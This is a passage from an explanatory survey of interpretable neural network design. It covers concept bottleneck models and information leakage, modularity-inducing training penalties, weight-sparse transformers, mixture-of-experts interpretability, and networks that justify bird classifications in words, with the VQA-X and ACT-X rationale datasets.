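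Faithfulness also depended on which modules the network had. Without a module for picking the largest number, *find* set to "touchdown" has to select only the longest touchdown instead of all touchdowns. Removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened faithfulness to 8.4 (lower is better) and reduced the answer score to 63.8. In networks trained without example layouts, removing an all-purpose module that extracts the answer straight from the passage improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score by 2.7 points.

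### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model takes supervision of the intermediate steps further. It first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the idea by grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and by identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes.

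Let g be the part of the network that turns an input x into concept scores and f the part that turns concept scores into a label. The training data give the true concepts c and the true label y. With a concept loss L_C and a task loss L_Y, there are three ways to train:

| Training | g minimises | f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c), first | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), afterwards |
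| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, together with g |

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts but receives predicted ones at test time. In sequential training, it learns from the predicted concepts. In joint training, the task loss can also change the concept scores, and λ acts as an explanation weight.

| Model | Error in x-ray grade (scale 0–3) | Wrong bird species |
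|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On x-rays, the bottleneck slightly improved accuracy, measured by root mean square error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On birds, every bottleneck model did worse than the ordinary network.

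Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which all the relations are linear. With a very large training set, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's avoidable error to the ordinary model's is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the amounts of noise in the labels and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and labels four times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most about 0.21. A bottleneck should therefore help most when a few reliable concepts stand between a complicated input and an unreliable label. The formula assumes that the concepts contain everything needed to predict the label.

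### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can change that concept score, and f then produces a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on birds, though a large improvement took several.

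The bird result is optimistic. The researchers used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes, so each "corrected" attribute was a fact about the species as well as about the bird in the photograph. They also assumed that the person correcting the attributes never makes a mistake.

Corrections worked best with independent training, because f had learned from true concepts. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts very little weight, correcting its concept scores to the true values slightly increased the error. This model's f was therefore using something in the scores besides the concepts.

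### Leakage

Researchers call this problem leakage. A concept score leaks if it carries more information about the label than the concept itself does, or in symbols

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted score, C the true concept, Y the label, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate it with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. A network could score "fur" slightly above "tail" for every cat and do the reverse for every dog. Both concepts would be correct, and f could still tell the animals apart from the tiny difference.

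Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by training x-ray models with only one concept. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts. The single number labelled as one symptom evidently contained much of the information about the grade. Sequential and independent models did about as well as the predictor given the true value, which suggested that joint training caused the leakage.

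Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage in sequential training too. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so neither concept was ever true and f should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time. The concept scores still varied with how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and f had learned to use that variation. They had not trained g to tell odd from even, so keeping the task loss away from the concepts is not enough to rule out leakage.

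### Remedies and their costs

The obvious fix is to pass only a yes or no for each concept, which removes the small differences between scores. On birds, Havasi and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 82.7% for the best joint model. They recovered most of the loss by predicting the concepts one after another, each in light of the earlier ones, so that "fur" makes "scales" unlikely. This version identified 81.7% of the birds and got all 112 attributes right for 81.4%. A joint model with λ = 0.01 had similar label accuracy (82.1%) but got all the attributes right for only 0.1% of the birds. Corrections improved the yes-or-no models, while the sequential and joint models, which pass scores, got worse.

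Yes-or-no concepts can leak information too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless ones can capture a good deal about an image. Yes-or-no concepts also can't supply information that the list of concepts leaves out, so Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no units that the network learns for itself. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) objects that a side channel sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to make corrections. The objection about interpretability is fair, since the new units have no names. But corrections still worked in Havasi and colleagues' tests, although on birds they were less effective when the model had only one or two groups of named attributes.

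Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is desirable because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 extra unnamed units identified 73.3%. To keep corrections effective, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that measures the task error after replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values. This trains f to use the named scores, while the other units supply the missing information. With the added loss, the model's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species included an average of 4.3 of the independent model's top five attributes, compared with 2.0 without it.

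That is good evidence that the named attributes keep their role. However, most of the 26-point gain must come from information outside the 22 attributes, so listing them only partly explains these predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a model without leakage has the same gaps in its concepts and is much less accurate.

A model can have a low leakage score and still ignore its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage (0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck) predicted the label directly from the image, without using its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests concept use more directly by inserting wrong concepts as well as right ones. If the label depends on the concepts, wrong ones should make accuracy drop sharply.

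### Bottlenecks in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a layer of named units to pretrained language models. For text classification, ChatGPT proposed concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for bad reviews, and another model scored how closely each text matched each concept. The bottleneck model's accuracy averaged 92.9% over four datasets, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary model. It rose to 96.5% after the researchers "corrected" the training scores by setting a text's score to zero for every concept that belonged to a different class.

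This nearly closes the gap, but the correction makes the concept targets depend on the class label. If a favourable review complains about the price, its target for "overpriced" is set to zero. A unit can then do well in training by recognising unfavourable reviews in general, which is another form of leakage.

One test suggests that the names still describe, at least partly, what the units do. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit, the model's predictions for 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of these reviews as containing complaints about prices.

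Writing text is harder, because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. Sun and colleagues gave the relatively small Llama 3 8B a few named units (for news, one for each of four topics) and a larger set of unnamed ones. The model could rely on the unnamed units and bypass the named ones. To prevent this, they trained a classifier to detect the topic from the unnamed units, and trained those units to make the classifier fail. They then turned up one named unit at a time and checked whether the generated text matched the unit's name.

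| Dataset | Text matched the chosen unit | Without the opposing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 95% | 69% |
| AG News (four topics) | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 76% | 21% |

But the text was somewhat less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how badly another language model predicts the text, was higher than the ordinary model's on three of the four datasets. On Yelp it was roughly double, at 13.0 compared with 6.6. Sun and colleagues consider such differences minor, since the perplexity of broken text can reach about 500.

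In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a caption. The system writes one for each image, and a text classifier predicts the label from it. On the 20 flower classes that the system most often got wrong, adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8%. However, the researchers took the concept from the correct class, so it also hinted at the answer. The result shows that the classifier responds to the words in the caption, but a person who didn't already know the flower might not choose such a helpful concept.

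### Accuracy with extra labels and with a bottleneck

Concept labels can improve accuracy even when a bottleneck reduces it. Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with the concept labels as an auxiliary loss, leaving it free to use anything in the image for its predictions. Its error on birds was 16.2%, compared with 17.5% for the network without concept labels, and its error on x-rays was 0.425, compared with 0.441. Forcing predictions through the concepts turned the gain on birds into a loss, much as the simpler counters and isolated words did in the module networks. In the unrestricted network, however, changing a concept score doesn't change the answer.

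The bottleneck did much better than the ordinary network when the backgrounds changed between training and testing. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one kind of place in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so in training the attribute appeared against many backgrounds, which made the background a poor predictor of it. The comparison didn't include the ordinary network with concept labels, so we can't tell how much of the improvement required the bottleneck.

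Supervised modules have a mixed record on test data that differs from the training data. Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on DROP questions that need a maximum or a "greater than" comparison, then tested it on questions that need a minimum or a "less than" comparison. Supervising the modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. On NLVR2, they tested three networks on longer layouts and new combinations of modules, and the least faithful network tended to do best.

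## Can ordinary networks and language models be trained into readable parts?

Neural module networks and concept bottlenecks both require people to decide in advance what the parts will be. Researchers have also tried changing the training so that parts form without anyone designing them. These parts help explain a network only if they interact so little that a person can study each one alone, and only if the person can then say what it does. Whether the network stays accurate is a separate question. Several methods have succeeded on one of these three counts and failed on the others.

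### Penalties that pull a network apart

A cluster is a group of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured how cleanly a layer divides into clusters by the share of its squared weights that lie inside them:

C = (sum of wᵢⱼ² where i and j are in the same cluster) / (sum of all wᵢⱼ²)

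Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between unit i in one layer and unit j in the next. Suppose two input units and two output units are split into two clusters, each with one input and one output. If the weights inside the clusters are 3 and 2 and the two weights between them are 1, then C = (9 + 4) / (9 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 0.87. With k equal clusters, random weights give a C of about 1/k.

Ordinary training doesn't produce clear clusters. Golechha and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used a clustering algorithm to divide a layer in two. C came to about 0.6, when random weights would give 0.5. They then made separation a goal of the training by subtracting C from the loss:

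total loss = task loss − λC

This separated the clusters well. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two passes through the training text raised C for four clusters from 0.24 to 0.97. A small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 solved the task completely with no connections left between its clusters.

The circuits also became smaller. A circuit is the part of a network that is enough to perform one task, and the researchers found each one by removing connections one at a time and leaving out those that made no difference. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the clustered network's. By the paper's count, the loss penalised only 0.4% of the network's connections, so most of the reduction must have come from changes in how the rest were organised.

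But the clusters' functions weren't any clearer. Golechha and colleagues switched off every cluster except one to see which classes the network could still recognise, then switched off only that one to see which classes it could no longer recognise. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but the ordinary network also contained similarly specialised blocks when it was divided arbitrarily. In a version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, the clusters didn't specialise in any branch of chemistry, with or without the new loss. The clustered version also performed worse, although Golechha and colleagues conclude that performance generally held up. The GPT-2 results are inconclusive because the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same chart.

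It isn't surprising that separation alone didn't give each cluster a distinct task. The loss rewards weak connections between clusters regardless of what they compute, and recognising ten kinds of object may not divide naturally into four independent tasks.

Separate parts did acquire recognisable jobs in an experiment where the task had obvious divisions. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used reinforcement learning to train agents that move around a small grid to reach a goal or a key. They built on brain-inspired modular training, a method that Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed in 2023. It gives every unit a position in space and makes long connections cost more than short ones, because long nerve fibres cost a brain space and energy. Leaving out a constant that adjusts the distances, the penalty is

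penalty = λ Σ log(dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ| + 1)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between units i and j. Because of the logarithm, one large weight costs less than two weights of half the size, so training favours a few strong connections. Every so often the training program also swaps the positions of units in a layer if that lowers the penalty, which brings units that work together closer to each other.

The networks developed one module for moving left and right, another for moving up and down, and, in a three-dimensional grid, a third for moving forward and backward. Soligo and colleagues confirmed what each module did by setting all of its weights to −50, which effectively disables it. This reduced up-and-down moves by 95% in one network and forward-and-backward moves by 83% in another. In the grids with moving obstacles, an agent with a disabled module reached its goal less often, but the share of its actions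 that ended in failure didn't rise, so the remaining modules still produced sensible moves.

At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the success rate fell by 0.8% in the key-finding task but by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two tasks with obstacles. The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units.

A simpler network can also make it easier to see when a model relies on a shortcut. Soligo and colleagues used the same penalty to train an agent to play the video game Pong. The agent formed only one module, but the few remaining connections showed that it relied heavily on the opponent's position. This shortcut worked because the opponent always followed the ball, and it would fail against a different opponent. When they retrained the agent without that input, it played only slightly worse.

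### Noise, and the data needed to find modules

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, studied a task with perfectly independent parts. The network receives four numbers and has to output four others, each of which depends on only one input:

y₁ = f₁(x₁), y₂ = f₂(x₂), y₃ = f₃(x₃), y₄ = f₄(x₄)

A network can keep the four calculations separate, or it can mix them in its middle layers as long as the unwanted contributions cancel before the output. There are far more mixed solutions than separate ones, and ordinary training found a mixed one.

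The researchers then added random noise to every unit during training, with

variance of the noise = σ² |h|^α

where h is the unit's activity and σ sets the overall strength. With α = 0, every unit gets the same amount of noise, and the network stayed mixed. With α = 1, which resembles the irregular firing of nerve cells, or α = 2, busier units get more noise, and the network separated into four modules. Noise upsets the cancellation on which a mixed solution depends, so x₂ starts to cause errors in y₁. That alone can't explain why equal noise failed. Qian and colleagues show mathematically that, in a network with one hidden layer, equal noise acts like an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which is the same for mixed and separate solutions.

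They also derived a penalty that has the effect of the α = 2 noise without the randomness:

penalty = Σ wᵢⱼ² hᵢ²

where hᵢ is the activity of the unit at the start of the connection. A very active unit with strong outgoing connections is expensive. A unit with weak outgoing connections costs almost nothing, so it remains available for training to use later, whereas a penalty on activity alone left some units permanently inactive.

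The modules also reflected the order of the task's steps. In one variant, the task required combining the second and third inputs before applying the four functions. The trained network combined those two in its first layer and kept four separate streams after that. When the combination had to come at the end, it happened in the last layer.

Stronger noise made the modules clearer but again increased test error, so the researchers chose a strength that roughly balanced the two.

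The larger obstacle is data. For a task with D independent inputs, the number of training examples needed before modules appear grows roughly as

D × mᴰ

where m is the number needed for a single input. If m is 10, two inputs need on the order of 200 examples and four need 40,000. To learn that x₂ has no effect on y₁, the network needs examples that lie close together in all four inputs, and these become rare as inputs are added. A learner that already knew the structure could manage with about 10 examples, since each one would teach it about all four functions.

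Modules help a network once it has them. Networks that Qian and colleagues built with separate channels from the start generalised far beyond their training data, and better than networks without separate channels. But the penalty doesn't let an ordinary network learn from limited data, because finding the modules takes the data that having them would save. Bahdanau and colleagues met much the same problem when their networks had to find the right layout themselves.

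### Language models with most weights at zero

A more basic difficulty with ordinary language models is that almost everything in them connects to everything else. These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one. Each entry in the list is called a channel. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's, and other layers process each token separately. A unit usually connects to nearly all the channels, so a concept can be spread over many of them, and the same channel can help represent many concepts.

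Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, prevented this at OpenAI by removing nearly all the connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

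The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes (units and channels) that could still do it. They froze every other node at its average value over the training data, so that it could carry no information about the example in question. The search minimised

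task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets the price of a node, and the resulting circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They also did the reverse, knocking out the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. The model then did very badly at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well.

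The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. An early layer computes two numbers from the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, so it works as a quote detector. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. After `hello`, an attention layer uses the detector value to locate the opening mark and copies its second number to the current position. Because that number is positive, the model predicts a double mark; if it were negative, the model would predict a single one.

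Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. This circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. Long lists also caused the same mistake in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Successful predictions like these are much better evidence that an explanation is faithful than a sensible-looking diagram is.

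The researchers hand-picked three circuits that looked simple, spent about a day working on each, and only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. Freezing nodes at their average is also a fairly lenient test. In early experiments, the circuits performed much worse when the supposedly irrelevant nodes took values from other, randomly chosen inputs.

Removing more weights from a model of a given size made it worse at predicting text. Starting with a larger model and keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, but scaling the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights was hard. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros.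 Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models.

They suggest using a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one instead. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, both with four layers, and added "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark.

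### What the experts in a language model do

Many of the largest language models already consist partly of separate sub-networks, which developers adopted to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain a set of small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and activates only a few:

output = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight from the router, which is zero for experts it doesn't select. Nobody assigns the experts their jobs, and researchers have disagreed about whether they specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or in particular kinds of word.

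Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, first tested how well a simple classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code, from the activity of a single neuron. Across 12 models, the best neurons inside experts did better than the best neurons in ordinary layers, and the advantage was larger in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the classifier was given only tokens that the router had sent to the expert in question, and that routing had already done part of the sorting.

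They then tested whether each expert could be described as a unit. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, read 20 passages in which the expert had made an especially large contribution and wrote one sentence on what the expert does. In a separate step, the same model used that description to pick out the expert's passages from a new set of 20, half of which belonged to other experts. Most of the hundreds of experts they tested had F1 scores above 0.8, compared with the 0.67 that accepting every passage would score.

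The experts' jobs were mostly narrow. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics; another helps complete the names of chemicals; and a third deals with the provinces and districts of Iran. To check this without relying on the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues sorted one model's vocabulary into groups and measured how far each expert's preferred words differed from its layer's average. In the late layers, the experts stood out far more with 5,000 narrow groups than with 10 broad ones.

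To test whether the descriptions also predict an expert's influence, the researchers wrote new sentences for 30 experts in one model. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert was supposed to become active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer to the expected word. When the sentence was meant for a different expert, the router left the original expert out 80% of the time. The researchers calculated these contributions from the expert's output and didn't remove any experts, so we don't know how often the model would have produced the word without the expert. A description based on an expert's strongest contributions may also leave out much of what the expert usually does.

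*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem that remains even if every expert has a clear job. The layer adds the selected experts' outputs together, and each expert can change every number, or coordinate, in the result, so a single coordinate may combine contributions from several unrelated experts. In the paper's design, each of 768 experts receives the full input but contributes to only one of 768 output coordinates, and the router selects 38 experts for each token.

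They measured how well people might describe the coordinates by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, write a description of each one and score it on new passages. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so they corrected for this:

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

where r is the score of the coordinate's own description and q is the score of a description borrowed from another coordinate. They also repeated the measurement after a random rotation, which replaces each coordinate with an arbitrary mixture of all of them.

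| Model | Specificity | Specificity after random rotation | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.375 | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.268 | 0.289 | 2.220 |
| Wide experts | 0.523 | 0.384 | 2.417 |

In the first two models, the coordinates were no easier to describe than arbitrary mixtures. The low score of the standard mixture of experts doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, who studied neurons inside the experts and whole experts. Mankash and colleagues studied the sum of the experts' outputs, which can be hard to read even if each output is clear.

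The wide experts had clearer coordinates but predicted the next token less well than the standard mixture of experts. The losses correspond to typical probabilities for the correct next token of 8.6% for the ordinary transformer, 10.9% for the standard mixture and 8.9% for the wide experts. The wide experts therefore kept only about 15% of the standard mixture's improvement over the ordinary transformer. The standard mixture used about 3% more computation per token than the other two and had the most parameters.

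The coordinates also gave the researchers some control over the model. After "A right angle is 90", it predicts "degrees". They took the values of seven coordinates active at that point, amplified them slightly, and added them while the model was processing "A rectangle has four". This changed its top prediction from "sides" to "degrees", and none of 500 random sets of coordinates did the same. But the researchers had selected this example, and another test showed that a few coordinates may explain little of a prediction. Switching off four coordinates described as relating to numbers and measurement lowered the probability of "degrees" after the first prompt only from 71.5% to 67.0%. The scores for specificity come from a single trained model of each kind.

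### Modules that appear after a change of coordinates

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers can miss modules by looking for them in individual neurons. Suppose one task depends on a quantity a and another on a quantity b, and two neurons have activities a + b and a − b. Removing either neuron harms both tasks, so the network seems to have no modules. But half the sum of the two activities is a, and half the difference is b, so researchers can use these combinations to remove a without changing b.

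To find such combinations in a real network, Saha and colleagues learn a matrix Q that converts the neurons' activities h into new coordinates:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

Training selects the matrix Q so that z_A contains the information required for the first task and z_B the information required for the second. The study compares three kinds of matrix. The strictest can only reorder the neurons, the next can rotate the coordinates, and the most flexible can also stretch and skew them within a limit. The test then sets z_A to zero, converts back to the original neurons and runs the rest of the network. If this harms only the first task, and removing z_B harms only the second, the result is a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists treat as the best evidence that two abilities rely on separate parts of the brain.

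They tried this on recurrent networks that had learned 11 simple tasks modelled on psychology experiments, such as responding in the direction opposite to a signal or reporting which of two signals is stronger. The networks used either softplus or tanh as their non-linear function. In the table, a higher score means that each removal harmed its own task more and the other task less.

| Network | Individual neurons | After a rotation | After a flexible linear change |
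|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had looked at individual neurons and concluded that tanh networks are not modular. Finding a better way to assign neurons to tasks hardly helped, with a score of 0.08. The two tasks relied on partly separate activity, but that activity was spread across the same neurons. Qian and colleagues, who also looked for modules made of individual neurons, had little success using their penalty with tanh.

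The evidence from larger models is weaker. In Swin-Base, an image-recognition network, Saha and colleagues looked for separate coordinates for a picture's content and artistic style. After a flexible linear transformation, an image's nearest neighbours in the style coordinates shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content coordinates. When they could only reorder the neurons, the ratio was 1.1. They found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. But in these models they only compared neighbours and didn't remove anything to see which ability suffered. The results therefore show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately.

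A flexible enough matrix could create the separation it is supposed to discover. To address this, Saha and colleagues limited how much Q could stretch the coordinates, tested it on new data, and report control experiments whose results suggest the structure was already in the network. The removal test on the recurrent networks is the best answer, because changing coordinates alone does not change the network's behaviour. Any effect on the tasks therefore comes from the removal, which could easily have harmed both.

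Anyone claiming that ordinary networks lack modules therefore needs to specify where the researchers looked. Golechha and colleagues found hardly any clusters in ordinary networks, but they measured weights between individual units, so their result doesn't rule out separation along other directions. Finding such directions doesn't make an ordinary network readable, because people have to name the two functions in advance and supply examples of each, and everything else stays in z_rest without a description. The method can neither reduce nor improve accuracy because it doesn't retrain the network.

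Separate directions also don't guarantee separate computation. The non-linear function in each layer acts on one neuron at a time. If a neuron's input is a + b, the function transforms the two quantities together, even though a person could have separated them before that step. In Soligo and colleagues' most strongly penalised obstacle networks, by contrast, the modules had no connections to each other anywhere from input to output.

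## How does a network learn to justify a decision in words and pictures?

Justification, the other approach in Darrell's lecture, adds a network that writes a sentence supporting each decision or marks the evidence for it in the image. The network that makes the decision can be an ordinary classifier and doesn't need readable parts.

### Descriptions, definitions and explanations

Hendricks and colleagues use a photograph of a western grebe to distinguish an explanation from a description and a definition. A description reports what is in the picture, such as "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water", but this would fit a Laysan albatross equally well. A definition lists what the species looks like, such as the western grebe's pointed yellow beak, white neck and belly, and black back. Because it stays the same for every photograph, it can be wrong about a particular bird.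 A definition of the downy woodpecker, for example, might mention the red spot on its head, which some of the photographed woodpeckers don't have.

An explanation has to be true of the bird in the image and distinguish its species from others. It might say that the bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. The red eye is crucial because it rules out the albatross. Darrell charted this with image relevance on one axis and class relevance on the other, placing explanations high on both.

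### A loss for each requirement

The system starts with a classifier that already recognises 200 bird species with 84% accuracy. The classifier passes its image features and predicted species to a recurrent network, which writes the sentence one word at a time. The training data are 11,788 photographs with five sentences each. The people who wrote those sentences described the birds but were not asked why each one belonged to its species.

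The relevance loss trains the network to predict the human sentence:

relevance loss = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀ … wₜ, I, C)

Here N is the number of training examples in a batch, w₀ … wₜ are the words so far, I is the image and C is the species. The formula applies cross-entropy to each word in turn. If the next word in the human sentence is "red" and the network gives it a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.6 to the sum.

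A network trained with only this loss tends to write descriptions, because it learns from descriptions. The loss also cannot single out the words that identify a species, because identification often depends on the whole sentence. For example, "an all black bird with a bright red eye" identifies a bronzed cowbird, although many birds are black and many have red eyes.

Hendricks and colleagues therefore trained another recurrent network to guess the species from a sentence alone. The probability that it gives to the correct species serves as a reward for the sentence s:

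R(s) = p(C | s)

discriminative loss = −E[R(s)]

total loss = relevance loss + β × discriminative loss

E is the average over the sentences the generator might write, and β sets the balance between the two losses. Suppose the sentence classifier gives "western grebe" a probability of 0.02 for a sentence that mentions a white neck and 0.40 for one that also mentions a red eye. The more specific sentence then gets 20 times the reward. The classifier was right about only 22% of human sentences outside its training data, partly because many of them fit several species, but guessing would have been right 0.5% of the time.

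The discriminative loss needs reinforcement learning, for the same reason that module layouts did. The relevance loss only needs probabilities for words that a person has already chosen. To earn a reward, the network must first write a sentence of its own by drawing words at random, and a drawn word, like a module in a layout, can't change by a small amount. Hendricks and colleagues get around this with the identity

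∇E[R(s)] = E[R(s) ∇ log p(s)]

where the right-hand side needs only the slope of the sentence's probability. In practice, the training program draws a sentence, looks up its reward and makes the sentence more likely in proportion to that reward. Even a poor sentence gets a small push. But all the probabilities have to add up to 1, so over many draws the sentences with high rewards gain at the expense of the others.

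### What each part contributed

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full model with four simpler ones. They scored the sentences with CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a sentence shares with the human sentences for the same photograph and gives more weight to rare phrases. For the species rank, they ranked all 200 species by how closely their human sentences matched the generated sentence, and recorded the position of the correct species. Two experienced birdwatchers also ranked the five models' sentences for 91 photographs. For both ranks, lower is better.

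| Input to the sentence writer | Discriminative loss | CIDEr | Species rank (1–200) | Birdwatchers' rank (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species only (definition) | no | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Image only (description) | no | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Image and species | no | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Image only | yes | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Image and species (full model) | yes | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The discriminative loss raised CIDEr by 10 points without the species as input and by 12 points with it. Adding the species as input raised it by only 3 to 5 points. So rewarding sentences for identifying the bird also made them more like what people had written about the photograph.

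The birdwatchers' preferences were much weaker. They gave the full model's sentences an average rank of 2.78, compared with the 3 expected if the five sentences were ranked at random. The definition model, which does not use the photograph, came second. The model trained with the discriminative loss but not given the species came second on CIDEr, yet the birdwatchers ranked it last, so CIDEr is a doubtful guide to what experts find explanatory.

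The full model also receives the species as an input, so it can earn its reward by describing what such birds usually look like, without relying closely on the picture. When Hendricks and colleagues labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a brightly coloured species, the model mentioned colours that weren't in the photograph.

### Collecting reasons from people

The bird model had only descriptions to learn from. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced two datasets of rationales, one for questions about photographs (VQA-X) and one for human activities (ACT-X).

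| | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 28,180 | 18,030 |
| What the rationale supports | 32,886 question-answer pairs | 397 activities |
| Written rationales | 41,817 | 54,090 |
| Average length | 8.6 words | 14 words |

For VQA-X, the researchers took questions from the existing VQA dataset but avoided ones like "What color is the banana?", where there is little to say beyond the answer. They used earlier annotations of how old a person would have to be to answer each question, and selected those requiring an age of nine or above. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers, so that a model can't do well by memorising a reason for each question. One rationale in the dataset for answering "yes" to "Can these people arrest someone?" is that they are Vancouver police.

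The ACT-X photographs are stills from YouTube videos. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because…" in at least ten words, without naming the activity. For a photograph of juggling, one annotator wrote that the man had two balls in his hands while two were in the air.

Other annotators outlined the image regions that best justified the answer, and Park and colleagues used these outlines only for testing. In all these tasks, the annotators already knew the correct answer, so they gave reasons for it rather than recording how they had worked it out. VQA-X is still used as a benchmark, for instance in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025).

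### Answering, pointing and writing

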